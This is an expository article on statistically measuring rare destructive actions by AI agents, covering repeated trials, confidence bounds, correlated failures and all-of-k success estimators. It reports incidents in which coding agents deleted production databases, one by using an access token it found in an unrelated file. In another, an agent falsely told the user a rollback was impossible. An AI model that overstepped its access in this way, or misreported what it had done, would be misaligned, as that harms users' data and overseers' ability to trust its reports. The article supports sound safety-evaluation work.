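# Measuring rare destructive actions by AI agents with repeated trials

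## Destructive actions and why repeated runs differ

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents write and run code, administer servers, send mail and make payments, and occasionally one deletes data that nobody asked it to delete. Developers try to predict how often this will happen by running the agent many times in a test environment and counting the bad runs. Counting works well when failures are common. When failures occur in one run out of many thousands, a test suite of ordinary size will usually produce none, but an agent in wide use makes enough runs to produce them regularly. Measuring such rates is mostly a problem in the statistics of repeated trials, and it requires precise definitions of a trial and a failure.

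### Agents, runs and scenarios

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, call a program an agent if its language model chooses which tools to use and then works from what they return. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as a shell command or a database query. The surrounding software, called the scaffold or harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the next call, and this repeats until the task ends. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and scaffold together. A rate measured with one scaffold may not hold for another.

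A scenario is a fixed starting situation, consisting of a task, tools, data and permissions. For example, a scenario might combine the task "Repair the failing login test" with a particular repository, database and set of credentials. A run, or trial, is one complete attempt by an agent at the task, from the instruction to the final state. Testers can run a scenario as often as they like, resetting everything to the same starting situation before each new run.

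### What counts as destructive

A destructive action is an unauthorised action by an agent that causes loss which is hard or impossible to reverse. The definition concerns the state of the world after the run, not the text the agent produced. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of messages and tool calls, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent's last message says the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, if an agent issues a command to wipe a disk and a permission error blocks it, the run contains no destructive action. An agent can also report success after a run that did contain one. Wang and colleagues use code to inspect the environment after each session because agents misreport what they did.

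Destructive actions also need to be counted separately from ordinary failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

Deciding whether an action is "unauthorised" or "hard to reverse" takes judgement. The same command to delete a table can be the assigned task in one scenario and a disaster in another. Agents can also lose data without deleting anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 207 file-related incidents and exploits, of which 44% involved writes, such as replacing real source files with placeholder stubs, and 39% involved deletion. A grader (the program, model or person that decides whether a run contained a destructive action) that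 checked only for delete commands would miss the largest group. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases involved data that was partly or wholly unrecoverable. These percentages are shares of reported cases, and people tend to report the striking ones, so they don't measure how often destructive actions occur per run.

### Two documented cases

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, the Cursor editor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave the sequence. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token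 in an unrelated file and used it to send the hosting company, Railway, one command that deleted a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. By Crane's account Railway's chief executive replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." ("Evals" are tests of AI systems; which ones he meant is unclear.)

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms Crane's description of the token, the command and the production volume, and accepts that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway's API carried out such deletions immediately, whereas its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Crane wrote that the backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it, leaving a copy three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also held offsite copies, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.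 Railway restored the data within days, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane also says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

Why the agent did it remains unknown. Crane published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The model wrote that text afterwards, in answer to a question, so it is poor evidence of what caused the choice, though it may be a fair reading of the transcript.

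The other case happened nine months earlier, in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build applications by chatting, deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software founders. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period in which no changes are allowed. According to the account SaaStr published, the loss came to 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles, and the biggest problem was that development work and the live site shared a single database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) and announced an automatic separation of development and live databases.

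After the deletion, the agent's messages stated that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SaaStr described the false statement as concealment and (in quotation marks) lying, while Masad said that the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation, as TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reported. Either way, anyone grading that run by the agent's messages would have recorded a permanent loss that had not occurred.

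Both companies got their data back, so neither case would count if a destructive action had to be strictly irreversible. The PocketOS case clearly qualifies as "hard to reverse", because Railway could not say for more than thirty hours whether recovery was possible, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records. The Replit case is more borderline. A tester has to decide before the first run whether a loss that a backup can repair counts as harm, because the measured rate may depend heavily on that decision.

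Neither incident shows how often the same agent would do the same thing again. Wang and colleagues studied this by rebuilding the Replit case offline, with a repository under a code freeze, a bug to fix, and a test suite that used the production database. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions. In a matched control, where the tests used a temporary database, the rows survived in all 15 sessions. The mixed results may partly reflect differences between models, since the sessions covered several, and a rebuild cannot show what happened inside Replit's system. Even so, the hazard Lemkin encountered causes harm in some sessions but not others.

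### Why the same scenario gives different results

A language model can reply differently each time it is given the same text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives 97% to the beginning of a command that lists a folder and 3% to the beginning of one that empties it, about three runs in a hundred will begin the command that empties it. Each drawn token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next one, so an unlikely draw early in a run can change everything that follows.

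A setting called temperature controls how strongly random sampling favours the likelier tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but repeated runs can still differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs for each of six agent configurations on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

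One reason repeated runs differ is floating-point nondeterminism, which Rabanser and colleagues mention. Computers round each intermediate result, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A server that handles many users' requests together may add the numbers inside a model in a different order from one moment to the next. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher.

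Conditions outside the model also vary between runs, because a scenario fixes only the starting point. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, delays, rate limits and retry rules among the sources of variation. For example, a check for an existing backup may return a result in one run and time out in the next, so the agent proceeds with different information. In tests of customer-service agents, a second language model often plays the customer, and its wording varies for the same reasons as the agent's. If the grader is also a language model, it may return different verdicts on the same transcript, which changes the number of runs counted as harmful.

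Small differences between runs grow over a long task. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of professional tasks in business software, the same model could do well in one run of a task and score zero in another. The spread was widest on tasks that involved several applications, which have more decision points where runs can diverge. Some results were steady; one model, for example, scored 0.10 in all three runs of a task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts to run-to-run noise. These studies measured task success, and destructive actions may vary more or less between runs.

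### Two layers of chance

Whether a run in real use destroys data depends on which situation arises and what the agent does. For PocketOS, the situation was a credential mismatch, a powerful access token in a readable file, and an interface that required no confirmation. The agent could not have deleted the volume without such a powerful access token, whatever output was sampled. Even with the access token, it might have stopped to ask the user, and perhaps would have in most runs.

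Wang and colleagues measured how agents behaved in fixed situations, using 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. Agents on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the hazard, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The higher rates are conditional on the agent already being in the dangerous situation, and the experiment has no data on how many real workspaces contain such a hazard. If one run in a thousand met a hazard of this kind and a quarter of those runs ended in harm, the rate of harm in actual use would be 1 in 4,000.

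Rerunning a scenario samples the agent's behaviour in that scenario, however many times one does it. Sampling the situations takes new scenarios.

### Notation and a running example

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | harm rate: the probability that a run contains a destructive action |
| p_i | harm rate in scenario i |
| S | number of scenarios in a test |
| m | runs per scenario |
| n | total test runs; n = S × m when every scenario gets m runs |
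| N | runs in deployment |

The overall rate p is an average of the scenario rates p_i, weighted by each scenario's share w_i of real use, so p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … over all scenarios. A test of S = 200 scenarios with m = 5 runs each has n = 1,000 runs in total.

Suppose a coding agent destroys data in 1 of 10,000 runs (p = 0.0001) and makes one million runs a day (N = 1,000,000 for a single day). It would average 100 destructive runs a day. The same p could arise if every scenario carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, or if 999 of every 1,000 scenarios were harmless and the remaining one had a harm rate of 10%. In the second case, ten runs of the dangerous scenario would include at least one harmful run about 65% of the time, while a million runs of the other scenarios would include none.

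### The binomial model and what a bound asserts

The usual model treats runs as tosses of a heavily biased coin. If each of n runs has the same probability p of harm, and the runs are independent, the number of harmful runs follows the binomial distribution:

P(exactly x harmful runs) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n runs are harmful. The probability of seeing no harm is (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 independent runs of the invented agent, that is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

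Runs are independent if, once p is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. This holds if every run starts from a fresh scenario drawn at random from real use, even though the p_i differ, because each run then draws both a new scenario and a new outcome. It can also hold for many runs of a single scenario, with p_i in place of p. A typical test suite runs each of several scenarios several times, which meets neither condition. In the concentrated version of the example, one harmful run raises the probability of harm in the next run of that scenario from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Leftover files from an earlier run, or a server fault that affects a whole batch, can also make runs dependent.

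An estimated harm rate of zero is rarely believable, even when a test shows no harm. Testers therefore report an upper confidence bound, the highest rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level. Wang and colleagues give a 95% bound of about 20% after 15 sessions without harm, and about 11% after 30. An agent with a true harm rate of 20% would complete 15 independent sessions without harm about 3.5% of the time (0.8^15), which testers conventionally treat as unlikely enough to disregard.

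The 95% means that if a tester computed bounds this way in a long series of tests, the true rate would be at or below the bound in roughly 95% of them or more. Claiming a 95% chance that this particular agent's rate is below 20% would require a further assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. Fifteen clean sessions are consistent with both an agent that never does harm and one that does harm in 1 run of 10,000, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. The bound also covers only the situations that the runs came from. Fifteen clean runs of one scenario put a bound on p_i for that scenario, but a bound on p requires scenarios that represent the ones the agent will meet in use.

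## How a small harm rate becomes frequent harm

How much harm an agent does depends on its harm rate and on how often people run it. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of a few thousand examples with deployments that may process billions of queries a day. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that its Codex agent had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reported 20 million users in August, citing the head of Codex. If each of those 20 million people started one run every twenty days, there would be a million Codex runs a day, the figure used in the running example.

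### From one run to many

Score each run 1 if it contains a destructive action and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score of one run is p, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

expected number of harmful runs = Np

This holds whether or not the runs are independent. The chance of at least one harmful run does need independence. All N runs are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives

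P(at least one harmful run) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. For p = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, both expressions give 0.6321.

| Runs by an agent with p = 0.0001 | Expected harmful runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically certain |

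Suppose an agent destroys a user's data in one of every 10,000 runs. A developer who tests it 500 times has about a 95% chance of seeing no harm. If the agent then runs a million times a day after release, it will destroy somebody's data about once every 14 minutes.

### In what sense an average understates risk

The fraction of harmful runs is an unbiased estimate of p if the tested scenarios occur in the same proportions as in real use. Over many 500-run tests of the invented agent, about 95.1% would give a rate of zero, 4.8% would give 1 in 500 (twenty times the true rate), and a handful would give more. Those results average out to exactly 1 in 10,000. But a developer usually runs the test once and will most likely see no harmful runs, which makes the agent look safe. A clean 500-run test supports only an upper bound of about 0.6%, which is consistent with as many as 6,000 harmful runs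 a day.

People also make the mistake of judging a fleet's safety by a per-run figure. The hypothetical agent is safe in 99.99% of runs, which is reassuring to someone who plans to use it once. But someone who starts ten runs a day has about a 31% chance of at least one destructive run within a year, and the fleet's operator has a hundred destructive runs a day.

Averaging across scenarios can also hide a high risk to individual users. In the concentrated version of the running example, where one scenario in 1,000 carries all the risk, the average of 1 in 10,000 correctly predicts the fleet's total but greatly understates the risk to a company whose nightly job is the dangerous scenario. At a harm rate of 10%, that company should expect a loss every ten nights and has a 96% chance of at least one in a month.

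Averaging can also hide how severe violations are. To compute a safety score, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by the mean severity, where low severity counts as 0.25 and high severity as 1.0, and subtract the product from 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks.

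### Risk that accumulates within a run

A run consists of many steps, and the same arithmetic applies inside it. Let h be the per-step hazard: the probability that a step is destructive, given that no earlier step was. If h is constant, a run of T steps has a harm rate of

p = 1 − (1 − h)^T

An agent that takes 100 steps per run and has p = 0.0001 has a hazard of about one in a million per step. With the same hazard and 1,000 steps per run, p rises to about 0.001, and a million runs produce about 1,000 harmful ones. Users are giving agents longer jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a skilled human more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

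Most steps can't destroy anything. Only 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls sampled in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) appeared irreversible, and that includes ordinary acts such as emailing a customer. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore count safety-critical opportunities instead of turns. They prove that if the hazard, meaning the chance of a violation given none so far, is at least ε at every opportunity, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The proof doesn't assume independence, because the chance of passing all n opportunities safely is a product of conditional chances, each at most 1 − ε. A hazard above zero at every opportunity doesn't by itself make eventual harm inevitable. If the hazard started at 1% and halved each time, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

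Shen and colleagues also found that the hazard can change a lot during a long interaction. They gave agents a safety rule, such as asking before deleting any email, and later had the user resume the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the task while breaking the rule in 1.0% of runs when the history was short, and also in 1.0% when the history was long but the user repeated the rule. It did so in 12.4% of runs when the rule was far back in a long history and the user didn't repeat it. So a constant h estimated from short sessions could be much too low for long ones.

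The largest body of data on task length concerns ordinary failure. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times each with two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. With the simpler scaffold, the mean single-run success rates were:

| Human time for the task | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
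| up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

How much scores fell on longer tasks depended heavily on the kind of work. A partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing, where a job that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls.

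Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant per-step hazard would predict. Their clearest example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps, it should succeed on 0.758^4, or 33%, of them, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. I don't think the conclusion holds in general, because eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. Six of the ten did worse than predicted on medium tasks, which are assumed to be twice as long as short ones. The multipliers are also guesses, and if long tasks had six times as many steps as short ones, even Qwen3 30B would have done better than predicted. The proposed explanation is that errors within a run are positively correlated. That doesn't obviously help either, because for a given average error rate, bunched errors leave more runs with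 no errors.

Researchers disagree more widely about whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed a constant hazard per minute of human task time. Ord gave up this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis of data from the evaluation group METR in which a declining hazard fitted every AI model's results better than a constant one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that curves of success rate against task length can't settle the question. If some tasks are risky and others safe, each with its own constant hazard, the successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the safe group, and the pooled hazard appears to fall. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information by showing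 how much the tasks differ. Under assumptions that the data can't verify, Zhao finds evidence that the average hazard rises at some point during a task for five frontier models in an older METR release, and mixed results in a newer one.

These findings concern task failure, and the hazard of destroying data may follow a different pattern. An agent that gives up early fails the task but has fewer chances to delete anything than one that keeps trying to get past an obstacle. Testers who want to know the harm rate of eight-hour runs therefore have good reason to test runs of that length.

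### When copies fail together

If runs are independent and p is small, the daily number of harmful runs approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean of 100, the standard deviation is 10, so nearly every day would have between 70 and 130 harmful runs, a range narrow enough that an operator could staff a recovery team for it.

Copies of one model have the same weights, and often the same scaffold, tools and instructions, so a single change can make all of them more dangerous at once, even if they don't communicate. For example, a hosting company might change an interface that 1% of the million daily runs use, creating a hazard like the ones Wang and colleagues rebuilt, where agents made the damaging mistake in roughly a quarter of sessions. At that rate, about 2,500 of the 10,000 runs exposed in a day would be harmful.

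To describe such days, let Λ be the expected number of harmful runs given that day's conditions. If the count is Poisson once Λ is fixed, then over many days

variance of the count = mean of Λ + variance of Λ

The simple Poisson model lacks the second term. Suppose Λ is 50 on ordinary days, but on one day in a hundred a faulty update raises it to 5,050. The mean is still 100 a day, but the standard deviation is about 500 instead of 10. A test on an ordinary day would measure a rate of 1 in 20,000, half the long-run rate, however many runs it included.

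Dependence between agents can raise or lower the chance that at least one causes harm. Bouke (2026) notes in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* that if each of N agents has a probability F of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident lies between F and the smaller of 1 and NF. For 50 agents with F = 1%, the chance is 39.5% if they are independent, but with dependence it could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% when all 50 fail only on the same rare occasions. The expected number of incidents is 0.5 in every case.

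Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model each agent's harm as a common shock plus an independent term. As the number of agents grows, the independent terms average out, but the common shock does not. Their parameters are illustrative, so the model shows the mechanism but doesn't estimate its size. Losses can also spread when only one agent fails. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) considers firms that rely on the same software service. If one agent disrupts the service, all of the firms lose income, but a count of harmful runs would include only that one run.

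There is little direct evidence from deployed agents, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges, but experiments on other tasks also suggest that agents' errors are correlated. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing models may help less than one would hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs from twelve different models failed the same tests far more often than independence predicts, and a majority vote among five achieved less than half of the expected gain in reliability. These figures depend partly on how one defines independence. Some questions are hard for everybody, and Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity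 of Monoculture*, shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish under a different baseline. This matters less to an operator, since simultaneous losses do the same damage whether they come from a shared quirk or a situation that would mislead any model.

Small counts make changes in the rate hard to see, which may be why self-driving cars look like a counterexample. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that their monthly incident counts were close to Poisson, with a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. By the formula above, the excess of 0.13 is compatible with an underlying rate whose standard deviation is 58% of its mean. The same relative variation around a mean of 100 would make the variance about 35 times the mean.

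### Benefits and the human comparison

One may object that these totals grow only because use grows, and that the benefits grow too. A million runs a day also repair a lot of software. People delete production databases too, so the fair comparison would be between the agents' error rate and that of people doing the same work.

I think this is right about the decision to deploy. Harm per useful task doesn't depend on N, so scale alone doesn't make an agent less worth using. If people would destroy data in 1 of 5,000 such tasks, giving the hypothetical agent a million tasks a day would cut daily losses from 200 to 100. This reduction applies only to work that people would otherwise have done. When agents take on new work, both the harm and the value of that work are additional.

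Despite this objection, p still has to be measured. A 500-run test would show no harm about 95% of the time for the agent and about 90% of the time at the human rate, so it could hardly distinguish the two. The comparison also needs a human error rate for the same tasks, with the same permissions and an equal chance of recovery. The choice between agent and person is often unclear too, since about 73% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to have a human involved in some way.

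Equal averages can also hide different kinds of risk. One wrong line in a manual can mislead a whole department, so *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) goes too far when it argues that people's behaviour is correlated only when they intend it. But a department works at human speed, so somebody may notice the problem after two or three losses, well before the hundredth. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A recovery team that can handle 200 losses a day would cope with human errors at the rate above, but an agent that causes 50 losses on most days and 5,050 on one day would overwhelm it.

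## All-of-k success: definition, estimation and results

All-of-k success is the probability that k runs of a scenario all succeed, and it is the usual way to report results from repeated runs. A company that gives an agent the same job every night needs to know how consistently the agent does that job, which an average success rate doesn't show. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs might always complete four jobs out of five and always fail the fifth, or it might fail each job about one night in five. Testers can distinguish these cases by running every scenario several times.

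### Definitions and origin

In measures of success, p_i stands for the probability that a run of scenario i succeeds, not for its harm rate. If runs are independent, k runs all succeed with probability p_i^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Averaging over S scenarios gives two measures:

all-of-k success (pass^k) = [p_1^k + p_2^k + … + p_S^k] / S

any-of-k success (pass@k) = 1 − [(1 − p_1)^k + (1 − p_2)^k + … + (1 − p_S)^k] / S

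With k = 1, any-of-k and all-of-k success both equal the mean success rate. As k grows, any-of-k success rises towards the share of scenarios that the agent can solve at all, and all-of-k success falls towards the share that it never fails. In a scenario where the agent's success probability p_i is 0.8, eight runs include at least one success 99.9997% of the time, but all eight succeed only 16.8% of the time.

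Any-of-k success, the older measure, suits code generation, where a developer can generate several programs, run the unit tests and keep one that passes. A customer-service agent can't discard a failed attempt in this way, because a wrong refund has already gone out. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed all-of-k success for work of this kind.

In their benchmark, a language model plays a customer, and the agent helps the customer using a database and a written company policy. The first version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A run succeeded if the final database matched the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contained the required information. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, succeeded in about 61% of retail runs, but its all-of-8 success was only about 25%. Each task's customer instructions and starting database were the same in every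 run, so the differences between runs came from sampling the two models' messages.

Like the model, the original task set is out of date. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. If the answer key for a task is wrong, a competent agent may fail every run, which lowers all-of-k success for reasons unrelated to reliability. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks. It also measures consistency by dividing all-of-k success by the mean success rate. This ratio is the probability that, after one successful run of a scenario, the next k − 1 runs also succeed. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, it was about 41%.

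### Estimating all-of-k success from a few runs

Testers don't know p_i. They run the scenario m times and count c successes. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k of the m runs. Score each group of k runs 1 if every run in it succeeded and 0 otherwise. The expected score of any one group is p_i^k, so the average over all groups also has expected value p_i^k, even though the groups overlap. Exactly C(c, k) of the groups contain only successes, which gives

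estimate of p_i^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The estimate is zero when c is smaller than k, and k can't exceed m. The matching estimate for any-of-k success is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), where the fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures. Testers calculate the estimate for each scenario and then average over scenarios. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that both formulas assume earlier runs leave nothing behind that could affect later ones.

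The plug-in estimator raises the observed success rate to the power k instead of counting combinations of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and a tester wants to estimate all-of-8 success. Only one of the 45 ways to choose 8 runs from 10 avoids both failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

The plug-in estimate looks more sensible here, and if the true success probability happened to be 80%, it would be exactly right. But the agent won't always succeed in exactly 8 of 10 runs. The table gives the possible results when p_i really is 0.8 and the true all-of-8 success is therefore 16.8%:

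| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over many tests | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The plug-in estimator is too high on average because the curve of p^8 bends upwards. One success too many raises the estimate by 26 percentage points, while one too few lowers it by only 11, so the errors don't cancel. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain the problem another way in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The plug-in estimate is the chance that k runs drawn from the record with replacement all succeed, so it can count a single successful run several times as if each were a new run. For any-of-k success, the curve bends the other way and the plug-in estimator is too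 low on average.

The unbiased estimator has a serious weakness of its own when k is close to m. In the example it can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, and only the 20%, which comes up in about 27% of tests, is near the true 16.8%. Its standard deviation is 30 percentage points, nearly twice the quantity it estimates. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance for one scenario with success probability p:

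variance = sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k, r) × C(m − k, k − r) / C(m, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

The part in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k runs share exactly r runs. Any two groups of 8 taken from 10 runs share at least 6, so the 45 possible groups together contain little more information than a single group. The standard deviation falls to 18 points with 20 runs and to 7 points with 100.

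Averaging over scenarios also reduces the noise. If 200 scenarios all had p_i = 0.8 and the agent ran each of them ten times, the average of the unbiased estimates would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The plug-in average would vary just as little, but around a value near 28.7%. The unbiased estimator is therefore the right choice for a benchmark average, though neither estimator is much use for a single scenario with ten runs.

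Error bars can mislead when every run succeeds or every run fails. Testers normally put the observed success rate into the variance formula, which in these cases gives a standard error of zero. But an agent with a true success rate of p_i = 0.8 would still complete ten runs without a failure about 11% of the time.

### Why the spread between scenarios matters

Even a perfectly measured mean success rate doesn't determine all-of-k success. Consider three agents that each succeed in 75% of runs overall:

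| How success varies across scenarios | Any-of-8 success | All-of-8 success |
|---|---|---|
| 75% in every scenario | 99.998% | 10.0% |
| Certain in half, a coin flip in the other half | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Certain in three quarters, impossible in the rest | 75% | 75% |

The three agents would rank equally on a leaderboard of mean success rates. But the first is unreliable on every job, while a user of the third can learn which jobs to avoid and rely on it for the rest.

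For a given mean success rate, all-of-k success is lowest when every scenario has the same success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states this as an inequality: all-of-k success is at least the mean success rate raised to the power k, provided that runs are independent once the factors they share are fixed. These factors may include the difficulty of the task, a prompt template or the state of a cache. A large gap between the two sides suggests that runs pooled across the test aren't independent draws with the same probability of success.

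GPT-4o averaged 61% success on retail tasks, and its all-of-8 success was 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, all-of-8 success would have been about 2%. Most of its all-of-8 successes must therefore have come from tasks where its chance of success was well above 61%. Raising a benchmark's overall score to the power k ignores these differences between tasks, and running each task more times would not fix the error.

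### Results for computer-use and business agents

Published results with enough runs to estimate all-of-k success at large k are still fairly rare. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, many papers report only the mean success rate, often from a single run, and few state how many runs they used.

One of the exceptions is *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026), which tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work on which some agents already score above people. The researchers ran GPT-5 ten times on each task in a scaffold called Agent S3. At least one run succeeded on about 78% of the tasks, and all ten succeeded on about 36%. So on roughly 42% of the tasks, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

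They then looked for causes, using three runs per task, and found that randomness in choosing tokens explained only part of the problem. When they set the temperature to zero and removed the effects of server load for three smaller models, all-of-3 success rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All-of-3 success was still clearly lower than single-run success for all three models.

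Larger models took part in further experiments, with these all-of-3 results:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, without specific feedback | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

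To make the instructions clearer, the researchers rewrote each task to include what the grading script would check. The improvement suggests that some of the apparent unreliability came from vague requests, which the agent reasonably interpreted in different ways across runs, while the grader accepted only one interpretation. Users who make vague requests still face this unreliability, though better wording can reduce it. The rows with retries are less relevant to unsupervised work. In the last one, a simulated user with access to the grading results told the agent what had gone wrong.

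A larger k can separate models whose average scores are fairly close. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the company's records. A run succeeded only if the final records contained all the required changes and no others.

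| Model | Single-run success | All-of-20 success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by 9 points on single runs and by 30 points on all-of-20, which counts a task as solved only if all 20 runs succeed. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so only about a tenth of them were beyond its ability.

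The all-of-20 figures are probably somewhat too high, because they appear to come from the plug-in estimator. With 20 runs per task and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks without a failure, which must correspond to a whole number of tasks. But 17.60% of 507 tasks is 89.2, and Qwen's 10.93% is 55.4. The plug-in estimator would produce such fractions because it gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a score of 0.95^20, or 36%, while the unbiased estimator gives it zero.

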